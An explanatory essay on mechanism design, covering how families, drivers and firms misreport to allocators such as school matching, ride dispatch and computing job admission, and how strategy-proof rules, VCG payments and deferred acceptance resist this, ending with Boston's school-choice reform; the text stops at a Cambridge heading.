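# How people and firms manipulate the algorithms that allocate shared resources, and how allocators can be built to withstand it

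## Central allocators and how their users can influence them

A central allocator is a rule, an algorithm or a trained model that divides a shared resource among the people or firms who want it. School districts use allocators to assign places, ride-hailing companies use them to send drivers to riders, and computing providers use them to decide whose jobs get machine time. These allocators depend on information from their users, who care about the result and so have a reason to distort what they report or change the behaviour the allocator records. Mechanism design studies allocation rules for such users. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, describes the field as a part of economics with an engineering outlook, one that assumes people act in their own interest and looks for rules that produce good outcomes anyway.

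New York City uses an allocator to assign children to public schools. Families rank the programmes they want. According to New York City DOE's *The Match*, the decision also depends on the number of seats at each programme, the child's priority group and, usually, a random number that determines who gets a place when a group has more applicants than seats. Some programmes rank applicants by school records or auditions instead. The process is designed to place each child as high on the family's list as possible.

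Every few seconds, the ride-hailing company Lyft gathers all waiting requests and available drivers and computes the best set of pairs. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) shows how waiting to pool requests can reduce total pickup time. Suppose driver B is two minutes from the first rider and driver A is three minutes away. A minute later a second rider appears, five minutes from B and ten from A. A dispatcher that immediately sends the nearest driver assigns B to the first rider and A to the second, for a total pickup time of twelve minutes. Waiting for the second request allows the opposite pairing, which takes eight.

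Providers of shared computing often have to decide immediately whether to run a task. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (Dehghan, Stein and colleagues, 2026) models a provider that receives one task at a time, each with a value to its owner, a duration and a demand for machines. The provider must accept or reject each task before it knows what will arrive next, and accepting it ties up capacity that a more valuable task may need later.

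### Inputs, objective, allocation and update

An allocator takes in data, scores the possible allocations against an objective, picks one, and updates its records or estimates before the next round. Lyft's system works this way. It takes in ride requests with their fares, drivers' positions, and the outcomes of earlier matches. Each possible rider-driver pair has a weight, and the objective is the total weight of the chosen pairs. The system picks the set of pairs with the largest total in which no rider or driver appears more than once.

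The weight on a pair measures what the trip is worth to the driver over the longer run:

$$\Delta = r + (1-p)\left(\gamma^{d}\,V(s') - V(s)\right)$$

Here $r$ is the expected fare, $p$ the chance of cancellation, $d$ the length of the trip and $\gamma$ a discount factor. $V(s)$ is what an average driver at that place and time can expect to earn in the hours ahead, and $V(s')$ is the same figure for the destination. A modest fare that ends somewhere busy can therefore beat a higher fare to a quiet suburb.

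Lyft's system estimates the values of $V$ from the stream of trips and corrects them after each round. A completed match moves the estimate for the starting point towards the fare plus the value of the destination, and an idle driver lowers the local estimate slightly. Lyft tested the method in 2021 by switching it on and off in blocks of hours across its markets. Requests that failed to find a driver fell by 13%, and the company estimated the extra revenue at over $30 million a year. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes learned matching with a similar purpose, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DiDi also uses a continually learned value function in its dispatch.

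The update can be much simpler than that. When a computing provider accepts a job, the machines are busy until the job ends. When a relief agency hands out supplies, its stock shrinks by that amount. Even with updates this simple, one user's influence affects everyone who arrives later.

A mechanism is the full set of rules that turns what users report or do into an allocation, and into payments where there are any. A report is what a user tells the allocator, such as a ranking, a value, a demand or a claim of need. Reports concern private information, which the user has and the allocator cannot observe directly. In the model of Dehghan and colleagues, all three features of a task are private: its value to its owner, its length and the number of machines it needs. The provider cannot measure the value, and it cannot check the length or the number of machines before it has to decide.

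### The channels open to users

Users influence an allocator most directly through what they report to it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the nonprofit GetUsPPE received more than 7,000 requests for protective equipment within three weeks and allocated supplies according to the needs that health facilities reported. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani, 2026) pairs this example with concerns reported by the US Government Accountability Office that states may have asked for more than they needed and that unreliable demand figures hindered sending supplies to the worst-hit places. No one measured how much overstatement took place. Electricity consumers may likewise misstate their preferences to secure a better tariff, according to *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*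 (2025).

Drivers influence a dispatch system less through what they report than through whether they have the app on, where they are, and whether their matches end in cancellation. These are all at least partly the driver's choice, and they affect both the current allocation and the estimates that shape later ones. One driver presumably has a tiny effect on Lyft's value estimates, but several hundred drivers who log off together near an airport could have a much larger one.

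Some allocators use measured traits rather than information people report. Lenders in developing countries turn records of mobile phone use into credit scores, and some aid programmes use similar data to decide who is eligible. Once people know or guess which habits count, they can change them. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) reports a field experiment in Kenya which found that some habits are much easier to change than others. For example, outgoing calls and texts are easier to manipulate than incoming ones, which depend on somebody else.

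Repeat users can also influence an allocator through their successive bids and demands. The owner of a computing job may exaggerate its value to get it accepted, or understate its size to make it look less burdensome, and each job accepted on false terms displaces later ones. Reports can also affect later prices. Dehghan and colleagues describe an earlier learned mechanism that sets payments from clusters of past reports.

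The last channel is identity. Each applicant to a New York school gets one random lottery number. A family that managed to enter the same child twice under different names would get two, even if it reported every ranking and priority truthfully.

### Manipulation, attack and honest use

Manipulation is a report or act that a user chooses for its effect on the allocation and that does not match the user's true preferences, need or situation. It differs from an outside attack in means and motive. A manipulating user works through the same forms and sensors as everyone else, whereas an intruder who breaks into the dispatch server bypasses the mechanism. Björkegren and colleagues distinguish their problem from adversarial machine learning, which deals with opponents whose aims are exactly opposed to the policymaker's. Someone who inflates a request for masks wants masks, and would usually be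 content for the rest of the system to work well. A designer can therefore get honest reports from such a user by making honesty the best way to get masks, an approach that would not work on a saboteur.

Manipulation is harder to distinguish from honest use. New York's school authorities advise families to include some programmes with fewer applicants per seat. A family that adds such a programme because it would welcome the place is responding to the rules, but nothing in its list is false. A student who studies harder because an exam decides admission changes both the data and the underlying fact, which Björkegren and colleagues count as a productive response. When a phone user sends extra texts to look creditworthy, the texts are real and accurately recorded, but they no longer indicate what the lender wanted to infer from them. Often the same act can be either honest or manipulative.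 A driver may decline a trip because it is time to go home or because a shortage of cars will push up the fare, and the allocator records the same refusal in both cases.

### One slot, two users

A small example shows what manipulation can do to an allocator that has no defence against it. One computing slot is free. User A values it at 6 and user B at 10. The provider wants the slot to go where it is worth most, so it gives the slot to the highest claim, charges nothing, and tosses a coin if claims are equal. The form accepts any claim up to 100. Each user can state the true value or claim the maximum:

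| A claims | B claims | Slot goes to | A's expected benefit | B's expected benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 100 | B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | coin toss | 3 | 5 | 8 |

A does better by claiming 100 whatever B does. B never does worse by claiming 100, and does better if A also claims 100. So both claim the maximum, the coin toss decides between them, and the expected total is ½ × 6 + ½ × 10 = 8, although 10 was possible. Nisan discusses the same rule for a free item and calls it "easily manipulated". *Lecture 8* (Mądry, Dudeanu and Giurgiu, 2012) removes the ceiling on claims and concludes that every bidder would bid infinity.

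The loss grows when users' values are further apart. Suppose ten users want the slot, and one values it at 10 while the other nine value it at 1. If all of them claim 100, the provider can't tell them apart, and the expected total is 1.9 out of a possible 10, the same as if it had held a lottery without asking for claims.

Yet the provider's own figures would look excellent. The winning claim of 100 is the highest, so the stated objective is at its maximum. An allocator can maximise its objective exactly on the reports it receives and still fail the people who submitted them, and a faster computer or a better optimiser would not change that.

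Economists described similar problems in the 1970s. Charles Goodhart proposed in 1975 that a statistical regularity will collapse once a government relies on it for control, in what his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997) calls a jocular footnote. A year later, Robert Lucas argued that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so a model fitted to behaviour under the old policy can give wrong predictions about the new one.

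### True welfare and strategy-proofness

The standard that the coin toss fails is true welfare, the total benefit to users measured by their true preferences, as opposed to the ones they reported. For computing tasks Dehghan and colleagues write it as

$$W = \sum_i x_i\,c_i\,v_i$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the provider accepts task $i$ and 0 if it does not, and $v_i$ is the task's true value. The factor $c_i$ is 1 only if the reported duration and demand were large enough for the real task to finish, so an owner who understates a job to squeeze it in gets no benefit from it. The provider chooses $x_i$ from the reports, while $v_i$ stays private. Only truthful reporting guarantees that the two line up.

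Recipients can also gain by misreporting their needs when an allocator aims for fairness rather than the largest total benefit. A relief agency, for example, may care more about the share of need it meets for each recipient. Salamat and colleagues simulated a planner who visits three recipients in turn, each with a private level of need. They worked out the fairest rule assuming honest requests, then let the recipients make whatever requests served them best. Across 1,440 scenarios, this harmed fairness most at intermediate scarcity. The average gap between the fairness scores under honest and strategic requests was 36.4% when supply was 40% of expected demand, and 34.0% when it was 60%. When supplies were scarcer, the planner held some back even from recipients who made large requests, so exaggeration gained little. When supplies were plentiful, everyone got what they needed anyway. The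 simulated recipients know the rule exactly and calculate without error, unlike real clinics, so the figures are a better guide to the strength of the incentive to misreport than to the harm to expect in practice.

A mechanism is strategy-proof if no user can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Write $U_i(\hat\theta_i, \theta_i)$ for the benefit, net of any payment, to a user whose true situation is $\theta_i$ and who reports $\hat\theta_i$. The condition is

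$$U_i(\theta_i, \theta_i) \ge U_i(\hat\theta_i, \theta_i)$$

for every user, every true situation, every possible misreport and every combination of reports from the others. That is a lot to ask. The highest-claim rule fails it in the second row of the table. A rule that Salamat and colleagues study passes: give each recipient what it requests up to a fixed cap. In their model surplus stock is a burden, so a recipient whose need lies below the cap would only harm itself by asking for more, and one whose need lies above the cap gets the cap in any case. For the computing slot a well-chosen price does the job, although impossibility theorems limit how far any such repair extends. New York's advice to families, that there is "no better strategy" than listing choices in their true order, amounts to a claim that its mechanism is strategy-proof.

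Strategy-proofness also affects who loses. Sincere users report truthfully under any rule, while sophisticated users choose whichever report benefits them most. If B in the example is sincere and A is sophisticated, A takes the slot every time, total benefit falls to 6, and B, who needed the slot more, gets nothing because B was honest. A strategy-proof mechanism removes this advantage because no report benefits a user more than the true one. Real populations presumably contain both kinds of user in unknown proportions. Salamat and colleagues simulate recipients who are either all honest or all strategic, and they identify the mixed case as a question for further work.

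## What rules can and cannot make honesty the best policy

Strategy-proof rules are hardest to find when a single decision binds everyone. Suppose several research groups share a computing cluster and must agree on one operating system. Each group ranks the candidates, and a rule turns the rankings into a choice. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that such a rule can be strategy-proof only under narrow conditions. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) states the result for any rule that picks a single option from ranked ballots without using chance. Either someone can manipulate the rule in some situation, or one voter is a dictator who always gets their favourite among the options that can win, or at most two options can ever win.

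In a majority vote between two options, honesty is the best policy, because voting for the less-liked option can only help it win. Manipulation becomes a problem with three or more options. The original paper, Gibbard's *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), used a more general theorem about games to prove the result for all significant voting systems without chance, so replacing rankings with points or scores does not avoid the problem.

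### A three-option vote

*Another direct proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite Theorem* (Sen, 2001) gives a short argument that can be followed in a small case. Ana and Ben must choose one of three options, a, b and c. Assume that the rule picks any option they both rank first, and that neither can gain by lying. Ana's true order is a, c, b and Ben's is b, c, a. Suppose the rule picks c, which looks like a natural compromise. In the table, the ballots then change one at a time.

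| Ana's ballot | Ben's ballot | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| a, c, b | b, c, a | c (supposed) |
| a, c, b | b, a, c | a |
| a, b, c | b, a, c | a |
| a, b, c | b, c, a | a |

In the second row the outcome can't be b, because Ben could then have submitted that ballot in the first row and got b instead of c. It can't be c either, because if Ben's true order were b, a, c, he could put a first, making the vote unanimous and getting a. So the outcome must be a. In the third row it must still be a, or Ana would do better by returning to her earlier ballot. In the fourth row Ben returns to his first ballot. If that produced b, he would have had a reason to submit it in the third row. If it produced c, Ana could put b first and get b, which her ballot in that row ranks above c. So the outcome is a again.

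Ben's ballot is the same in the first and last rows. Ana's true order is a, c, b, but by pretending to prefer b to c, she gets her favourite instead of the compromise. This contradicts the assumption that no one gains by lying.

The winner must therefore always be somebody's first choice. Similar swaps show that if Ana wins one disagreement, she wins them all, and Sen extends the result to larger groups by treating two voters as one. The proof needs only that, for any two options, a voter might rank one of them first and the other second, so assumptions about how people order their lower choices do not avoid the result.

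In *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) showed that a random false ballot from a random voter has a non-negligible chance of getting that voter a better result, unless the three-option rule is close to a dictatorship or close to having only two possible winners. Designers therefore cannot assume that lying helps too rarely to matter. The calculation treats voters' rankings as random, so it does not give the probability for any real electorate.

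### Adding chance

Adding chance to a voting rule helps a little. One strategy-proof rule draws a ballot at random and picks its first choice. Another draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. Gibbard described both in 1977 and called them unattractive. He also proved that every strategy-proof rule for ranked ballots is a lottery over rules of two similar types: "unilateral" rules, in which only one voter can affect the result, and "duple" rules, in which only two options can win. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extended the result from rankings to any finite set of messages that voters might send.

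These lotteries can leave everyone worse off than another choice would. Suppose Ana values a at 10, c at 9 and b at 0, while Ben values b at 10, c at 9 and a at 0. Drawing a ballot at random gives each an expected value of 5. Option c would give each of them 9, but the draw never selects it because neither ranks it first. Gibbard's 1977 paper shows more generally that, with three or more options, a strategy-proof rule must be a plain dictatorship if it never picks a lottery when everyone would prefer a different one.

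All of these theorems assume that users might rank the possible outcomes in any order. That assumption fits the choice of a shared operating system better than the assignment of school places, because a family usually cares only about its own child's place. If families pick places in a fixed order, the first family is a dictator in Gibbard's sense, but later families still choose from what remains, and no family gains by picking a place it likes less. Allocators that divide things up therefore have more rules available that make honesty the best policy than committees do. Each of these rules depends on an assumption about what users want, what they can pay or how many of them there are.

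### The revelation principle

The revelation principle partly answers whether a mechanism in which everyone bluffs could produce better results than an honest one. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each user's strategy is the best reply to the others'. Any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism can also arise under a direct mechanism, which asks users for their private information, and in which telling the truth is an equilibrium. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007), Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973, and Roger Myerson and others extended it at the end of that decade.

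A designer can make honesty the best policy by building the bidders' bluffing into the rule. *Contextually Private Mechanisms* (2021) mentions an auction in which the winner pays their own bid and two bidders have values drawn evenly from the same range, starting at zero. In equilibrium, each bids half of their value. The designer can instead ask for values, give the item to the bidder who reports the higher one, and charge that bidder half of the reported value. A bidder with a value of 12, who would have bid 6, now reports 12 and pays 6 if they win. Reporting 10 would have the same effect as bidding 5 in the old auction, which was a worse choice than bidding 6.

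The principle is most useful for proving that something can't be done, because a designer who rules out every honest direct mechanism has ruled out every mechanism. The Nobel account gives the example of Erika, who might sell a piano to Peter, when each knows only their own valuation. Without an outside subsidy, no mechanism that both enter voluntarily can guarantee a sale whenever Peter values the piano more than Erika does. If each valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best mechanism produces a sale only when Peter's valuation exceeds Erika's by at least 0.25.

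The principle does not make people report honestly under an existing rule, and the honest equivalent of a bad rule is just as bad. For the free computing slot that two users both claimed at the maximum, the equivalent direct mechanism collects their values but assigns the slot by coin toss regardless. Neither user has a reason to lie, but half the time the slot goes to the user who values it less.

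A rule can make truth-telling an equilibrium without being strategy-proof. In the half-price auction, a bidder does best by reporting honestly only if the other bidder is also honest and the designer was right about the range of values.

Honesty may also be only one of several equilibria. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) gives an example with two users who each report a 0 or a 1. Both are content if they both tell the truth or both lie, and both lose if only one of them lies. Joint lying is therefore as stable as joint honesty, but worse for the designer. Whitmeyer then adds a third message that is better for users than any lie, but worse than the truth once lies are ruled out. This eliminates the joint-lying equilibrium and leaves only honesty. Direct mechanisms cannot include a third message, and none of them does as well in this example. Whitmeyer proves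 that switching to a direct mechanism is guaranteed to be harmless only for a designer who assumes that users will play the equilibrium the designer likes best. If the designer can use unlimited payments and users' private information is independent, payments can remove the bad equilibria at almost no cost.

Honest reports can also take too much work to make. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) shows that the principle fails when it is a burden for users to compute or send everything they know. A firm with thousands of possible combinations of machines and hours might reasonably refuse to value them all.

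### Preferences with a single peak

One way around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is to find a setting where some rankings never occur. Suppose five groups must decide what share of a cluster to reserve for long jobs, with ideal shares of 10%, 20%, 40%, 70% and 90%. Their preferences are single-peaked if moving further from a group's ideal in either direction always makes the outcome worse for that group. A group whose ideal is 10% then never ranks 90% second while 40% is available, so the condition that Sen's proof needs does not hold.

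The median rule picks the middle report, here 40%. If the group that wants 70% reports 100%, the middle report is still 40%. That group can move the median only by reporting less than 40%, which moves the outcome further from what it wants. Likewise, groups that want less than 40% can move the median only by reporting more than 40%, which raises it. Under a rule that averages the reports, exaggeration can work. The average is 46% if every group reports honestly, but the group that wants 70% can raise it to 52% by reporting 100%.

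This protection depends on preferences having a single peak. Suppose the 70% group has a job that can't run on a reserve smaller than 60%. If it can't have that much, it wants the reserve to be as small as possible, so it prefers 20% to 40%. By reporting 0%, it moves the median to 20% and gains. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) applies Gibbard's 1978 theorem to machines that learn from several people's demonstrations. It rejects the single-peak assumption there because real tasks often have several good solutions with worse ones in between. Decisions with two or more dimensions are also harder. Taking the median of each dimension separately is strategy-proof if what a user wants on one doesn't depend on the others, but that is a strong condition for dimensions such as machines and memory.

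### Payments equal to the harm done to others

With payments, a rule can make honesty the best policy without restricting which options users prefer, but users must value outcomes in money and be able to pay. The general method is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, or VCG, named after the three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, credit William Vickrey with discovering that the right price makes truthful bidding a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the others do.

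The allocator picks the allocation $a^*$ with the highest total reported value. Each user then pays for the loss their presence causes to everyone else. In the version that Hoefer (2024), in *Designing Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms*, calls the Clarke pivot payment, user $i$ pays

$$p_i = \max_{b} \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(b) \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(a^*)$$

where $\hat v_j(b)$ is the value that user $j$ reports for allocation $b$. The first term is what the others could have had without user $i$, and user $i$'s report has no influence on it. What user $i$ can influence is their own true value for $a^*$ plus the others' reported values for $a^*$. An honest report makes the allocator maximise exactly that sum, so a lie can only lead it to an allocation that user $i$ likes less once the payment is counted.

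Three teams each want one of two identical computing slots. Team X values a slot at 10, team Y at 7 and team Z at 4, so X and Y win. Without X, the other two teams would have got 7 + 4 = 11. With X present they get 7, so X pays the difference of 4. Without Y, the others would have got 10 + 4 = 14 instead of 10, so Y also pays 4. Z pays nothing.

| Team | Honest result | Lie that changes its result | Benefit after the lie |
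|---|---|---|---|
| X (10) | wins, pays 4, keeps 6 | reports less than 4 | 0 |
| Y (7) | wins, pays 4, keeps 3 | reports less than 4 | 0 |
| Z (4) | no slot, pays 0 | reports more than 7 | 4 − 7 = −3 |

Every other lie leaves the result and the payment unchanged. X can report 5 or 500 and still pay 4. The same reasoning holds for each team, whatever the others report, because the price it would pay always comes from their reports.

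That protection covers teams acting alone, but it fails if they collude. Suppose Z agrees to report 0 in return for 1 from each of the others. X and Y still win, but their slots are free. After the side payments, X keeps 9 instead of 6, Y keeps 6 instead of 3, and Z has 2 instead of nothing. The provider loses all 8 of its revenue. Z has no reason to break the deal, because an honest report would not have won it a slot. True welfare is still 17, so the lost revenue might not matter much to a public provider that doesn't need it, but it would matter to one that uses it to pay for the machines.

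VCG can also need a subsidy. In the piano sale, Peter would pay what the piano is worth to Erika, and Erika would receive what it is worth to Peter. Someone else would have to supply the difference, which equals the entire gain from the sale.

Repeated allocation gives users another way to gain from misreporting. *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2025) studies a planner who must keep to a long-run limit, such as an energy budget. Standard methods set an internal price on the limited resource and adjust it after every round, so users can inflate or withhold demand today to influence tomorrow's price. A payment that covers only today's harm doesn't deter them. The planner can remove most of the incentive by freezing the internal prices for long stretches and adding occasional random rounds. The paper's best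 mechanism has an equilibrium in which reports are nearly truthful, and its total welfare loss over $T$ rounds grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$, which is close to the best possible rate even if everyone were honest.

### Monotone rules and critical payments

VCG also requires the allocator to find the exact best allocation, which can take too long when jobs of many sizes compete for many machines. Suppose a provider has ten machines. A large job needs six of them and is worth 12, and two smaller jobs need five each and are worth 9 and 8. If the provider uses a quick rule and accepts jobs in order of value per machine, the large job comes first, at 2 per machine, and leaves no room for the others. The total value is 12, although the two smaller jobs together would have given 17.

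If the provider combines this quick rule with VCG's payment formula, the large job's owner has to pay 17 for something worth 12. The owner would do better to understate the value and have the job rejected. VCG payments reliably make honesty the best policy only with the allocation rule they were designed for.

The quick rule can make honesty the best policy if winners pay a different amount, called the critical payment. The rule is monotone. Under a monotone rule, a user who wins with one value would also win with any higher value if the others' reports stayed the same (University of Edinburgh, 2026). The critical payment is the lowest reported value at which the user's request would still have been accepted. The large job stays ahead of the next one as long as it reports more than 1.8 per machine, so its owner pays 6 × 1.8 = 10.8 and keeps 1.2. Reporting more changes nothing, and reporting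 less than 10.8 forfeits that gain. The allocation is still worse than it could be, but nobody can gain by lying about value. In the example with two slots, the critical payment is 4, the same as under VCG.

A provider can easily break monotonicity by accident. For example, if it discards the highest claim as suspicious, the user who wants the resource most has a reason to report less.

The argument extends to other private information if the rule is also monotone in that information. In Dehghan and colleagues' model, a longer duration or a larger demand must never make the provider more likely to accept a job. An owner then can't gain by overstating a job's size, and one who understates it pays for a job that doesn't finish. Dehghan and colleagues also assume that the provider can see when a job arrives. Their allocator is a neural network built to be monotone whatever it learns.

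### Large populations

Some rules that users can manipulate in a small group become nearly safe in a large one. Suppose X now wants both slots and values the first at 10 and the second at 7, while Z still wants one at 4. The provider charges every winner the same price, the highest losing bid. If X bids honestly, it wins both slots at 4 each and keeps 17 − 8 = 9. If it bids for only one, Z gets the other, no bid loses, the price is zero and X keeps 10. True welfare falls from 17 to 14. With thousands of bidders and slots, withholding one bid would barely lower the price, so X would lose a useful slot and save almost nothing.

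Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish formalised this in *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (2019). They consider a user who knows roughly how the others' reports are distributed but not the exact reports. A mechanism is strategy-proof in the large if the most this user can expect to gain by lying shrinks towards zero as the number of users grows, for any such distribution in which every report has some chance of appearing. The uniform price meets this condition, but an auction in which winners pay their own bids does not, because a winner saves money by bidding less however many others take part. Deferred acceptance, the school-assignment rule that holds seats provisionally, meets it because it is already strategy-proof for students.

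This is weaker than approximate strategy-proofness, which caps the gain from lying at a small known amount, whatever the others report. Azevedo and Budish average over the others' reports, and they assume that those reports are independent and that each user is a tiny part of the whole. A cloud provider with one customer that buys a third of its capacity does not meet these assumptions, and neither does a city where several hundred drivers log off together.

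### Allocation without money

Many public allocators can't use prices, even where prices would make people honest. If a district sold school places by VCG, the places would go to the families prepared to pay the most, which would depend on wealth as much as need. A poor family might value a nearby school more than a rich family does and still be outbid. Fickinger and colleagues, discussing votes that cost money, note that when wealth is unequal, it is hard to tell from people's willingness to pay how much they benefit. Total value measured in money could then rise while true welfare falls. Citizens may also object to paying again for a service that their taxes fund, or think that some things should not be for sale.

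Having teams wait in a queue instead of paying money avoids part of this objection, but it wastes their time. Suppose the three teams queued for the two slots, and each winner spent waiting time worth 4 to them. The slots would be worth 17 to the winners, but subtracting 8 for the waiting would leave 9. Giving the slots to two teams at random would produce an expected value of 14, two-thirds of the 21 that slots would be worth to all three teams. A lottery can thus be better than a queue even when the queue correctly identifies the teams with the greatest need.

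Lin Zhou proved in 1990, in *On a Conjecture by Gale about One-Sided Matching Problems*, that without payments, no rule for giving one item each to three or more users, with as many items as users, can be strategy-proof, treat users with the same preferences equally, and be efficient. Efficient here means that no other lottery over allocations would make someone better off and nobody worse off.

A common compromise is to let users choose in random order, which is strategy-proof and treats equals equally. It can be inefficient when users rank the options the same way but differ in how much they care. Suppose three users all prefer the morning slot to the afternoon slot and the afternoon slot to the night slot. Two of them value the slots at 10, 1 and 0, and the third at 10, 9 and 0. Each user has a one-third chance of each slot, so the first two expect about 3.7 and the third about 6.3. Everyone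 would do better if the third user took the afternoon slot for certain and the other two tossed a coin for the morning slot. The first two would then expect 5 each, and the third would get 9. To find that arrangement, the allocator has to ask users how much they value each slot. By Zhou's theorem, any rule that always allocates efficiently based on those reported values and treats equals equally will sometimes reward a user for misreporting them.

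### Rules whose honesty users can see

Strategy-proofness helps only if users believe in it. Under VCG, team Y has to work out that reporting 7 is at least as good as reporting 5, whatever the other teams report. Some people won't follow the argument, and others will suspect a trick.

Shengwu Li's *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017) sets a stricter standard. Honesty is obviously best if its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of any other plan, judged at the first moment when the two plans would lead a user to act differently. The sealed VCG reports fail this test because Y's worst result from honestly reporting 7 is to get nothing, while its best result from reporting 5 is a free slot, which happens if Z reports 0.

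The sale can pass the test with the same slots and prices if the provider runs it as a rising clock. The price starts at zero and rises until only two teams remain. Z leaves at 4, and X and Y pay 4 each. Suppose Y thinks about leaving when the price is 3. Leaving gets it nothing, while staying until 7 gets it nothing at worst and perhaps a slot at a profit. Y can see this without thinking about the other teams. In Li's laboratory experiments, people chose the dominant strategy significantly more often when a mechanism was obviously strategy-proof than when it was only strategy-proof.

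Letting users choose in turn from whatever is left is also obviously strategy-proof, since each user can take the best remaining item. Asking for full rankings in advance and then applying the same order is not, even though it leads to the same allocation. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved in 2018 that no obviously strategy-proof mechanism can always reproduce the outcome of deferred acceptance, so families who use it largely have to trust the advice to rank schools honestly.

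## Misreported rankings in school assignment

School districts usually assign places using families' rankings and each school's priority order, which depends on factors such as siblings, distance and a lottery number. The debate about honest rankings mostly concerns two rules for combining this information. Under immediate acceptance, also known as the Boston mechanism, a seat is final as soon as it is assigned. Under deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1962, seats remain provisional until every student either holds one or has no school left to apply to.

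### Both rules on one example

Schools A, B and C have one seat each. Students 1 and 2 rank them A, B, C, and student 3 ranks them B, A, C. School A gives priority to student 1, then 2, then 3, and school B gives student 2 priority over student 3.

Under immediate acceptance, schools first consider only first choices, and every admission is final. Students 1 and 2 apply to A, which admits student 1. Student 3 is the only applicant to B and gets its seat. In the second round, student 2 applies to B but is rejected because the seat is taken, even though B prefers student 2 to student 3. Student 2 ends up at C.

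Student 2 can avoid this by ranking B first. Students 2 and 3 then both apply to B in the first round, and B takes student 2. Student 3 tries A next, finds it full and ends up at C.

Deferred acceptance starts the same way, with A holding student 1 and B holding student 3. When student 2 applies to B in the second round, B compares the two, holds student 2 and rejects student 3. Student 3 then applies to A, loses to student 1 and goes to C.

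| Rule and student 2's list | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | Got their stated first choice | Got their true first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate acceptance, honest | A | C | B | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Immediate acceptance, B first | A | B | C | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Deferred acceptance, honest | A | B | C | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Under deferred acceptance, student 2 loses nothing by applying to A first, because B will still consider a later applicant with higher priority. Lester Dubins and David Freedman proved in 1981, and Alvin Roth in 1982, that the rule is strategy-proof for students. The rule also prevents justified envy, which a student has when a school they prefer to their own admits someone with lower priority. In the first row of the table, student 2 has justified envy of student 3.

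In the middle row, two of the three students got the school they listed first, but one of them had listed it first only to be safe. The result would still look good in a district's annual report.

### Boston

Boston used immediate acceptance until 2005 and let families list up to five schools. When a group of economists first met the city's school staff in October 2003, the staff doubted that parents misreported their preferences. The staff named the Lyndon as the most popular elementary school. When the economists asked whether every family nearby ranked it first, the staff said of course not, because a child without priority had no hope of a place.

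Because nobody could observe families' true preferences, Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, looked for a way of ranking schools that was a mistake whatever a family preferred. They called a school overdemanded if more students ranked it first than it had seats. Such a school fills up in the first round, so ranking it second wastes that choice and can only reduce the chance of getting a lower-ranked school. A parents' group in the west of Boston had worked this out and advised its members to pair a popular first choice with a safe second one.

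Many families followed that logic. The Lyndon had 50 places, and 151 students ranked it first but only 45 ranked it second. The Quincy had 112 places, and 187 students ranked it first but only 35 ranked it second. The pattern was much weaker at schools that admitted children from the whole city and had no neighbourhood parents' group. The Timilty middle school had 263 places, and 618 students ranked it first while another 536 ranked it second, even though ranking it second gave them no chance of getting in.

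Of the 15,135 students in the main analysis, 2,910 (19%) listed two overdemanded schools first. Of these, 782 (27%) got no place at any school on their list, compared with 5% to 8% of all applicants. Much of that gap presumably comes from a preference for popular schools, which is risky under any rule. Only 63 of the 782 would have got a place at a listed school if they had deleted the second overdemanded one. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues treat this number as a lower bound on the harm, because it counts only one kind of mistake and one way to correct it. The evidence clearly shows that some families chose their rankings strategically and others did so badly, but it can't show how much true welfare the city lost.

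The superintendent, Thomas Payzant, recommended deferred acceptance in May 2005, mainly because it would let families list their true choices without hurting their chance of a place. He also argued that a strategy-proof rule "levels the playing field" for parents who strategise badly or not at all. His staff added that the city could give parents simple advice and learn from honest lists which schools families wanted. The change carried little risk. When the economists ran the old elementary school lists through both rules, deferred acceptance gave 73.7% of students their stated first choice, compared with 77.9% under immediate acceptance. The School Committee voted unanimously for the change on 20 July 2005, as Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues recount in an earlier version of their paper.

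Boston also considered a second strategy-proof rule, called top trading cycles, because deferred acceptance can miss swaps that students would welcome. Suppose student 1 has top priority at A but prefers B, and student 2 has top priority at B but prefers A. Student 3 also wants A most and ranks between them in A's priority order. Under deferred acceptance, student 3 displaces student 2 at A, student 2 then displaces student 1 at B, and student 1 displaces student 3 at A. Students 1 and 2 end up with their second choices and student 3 with C. Top trading cycles lets students 1 and 2 trade their priorities, so both get their favourite school and student 3 still gets C, but student 3 now has justified envy of student 2. Payzant also objected that a priority such as having a sibling at a school applies only at that school and families shouldn't trade it.

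### Cambridge: reading true preferences from strategic lists

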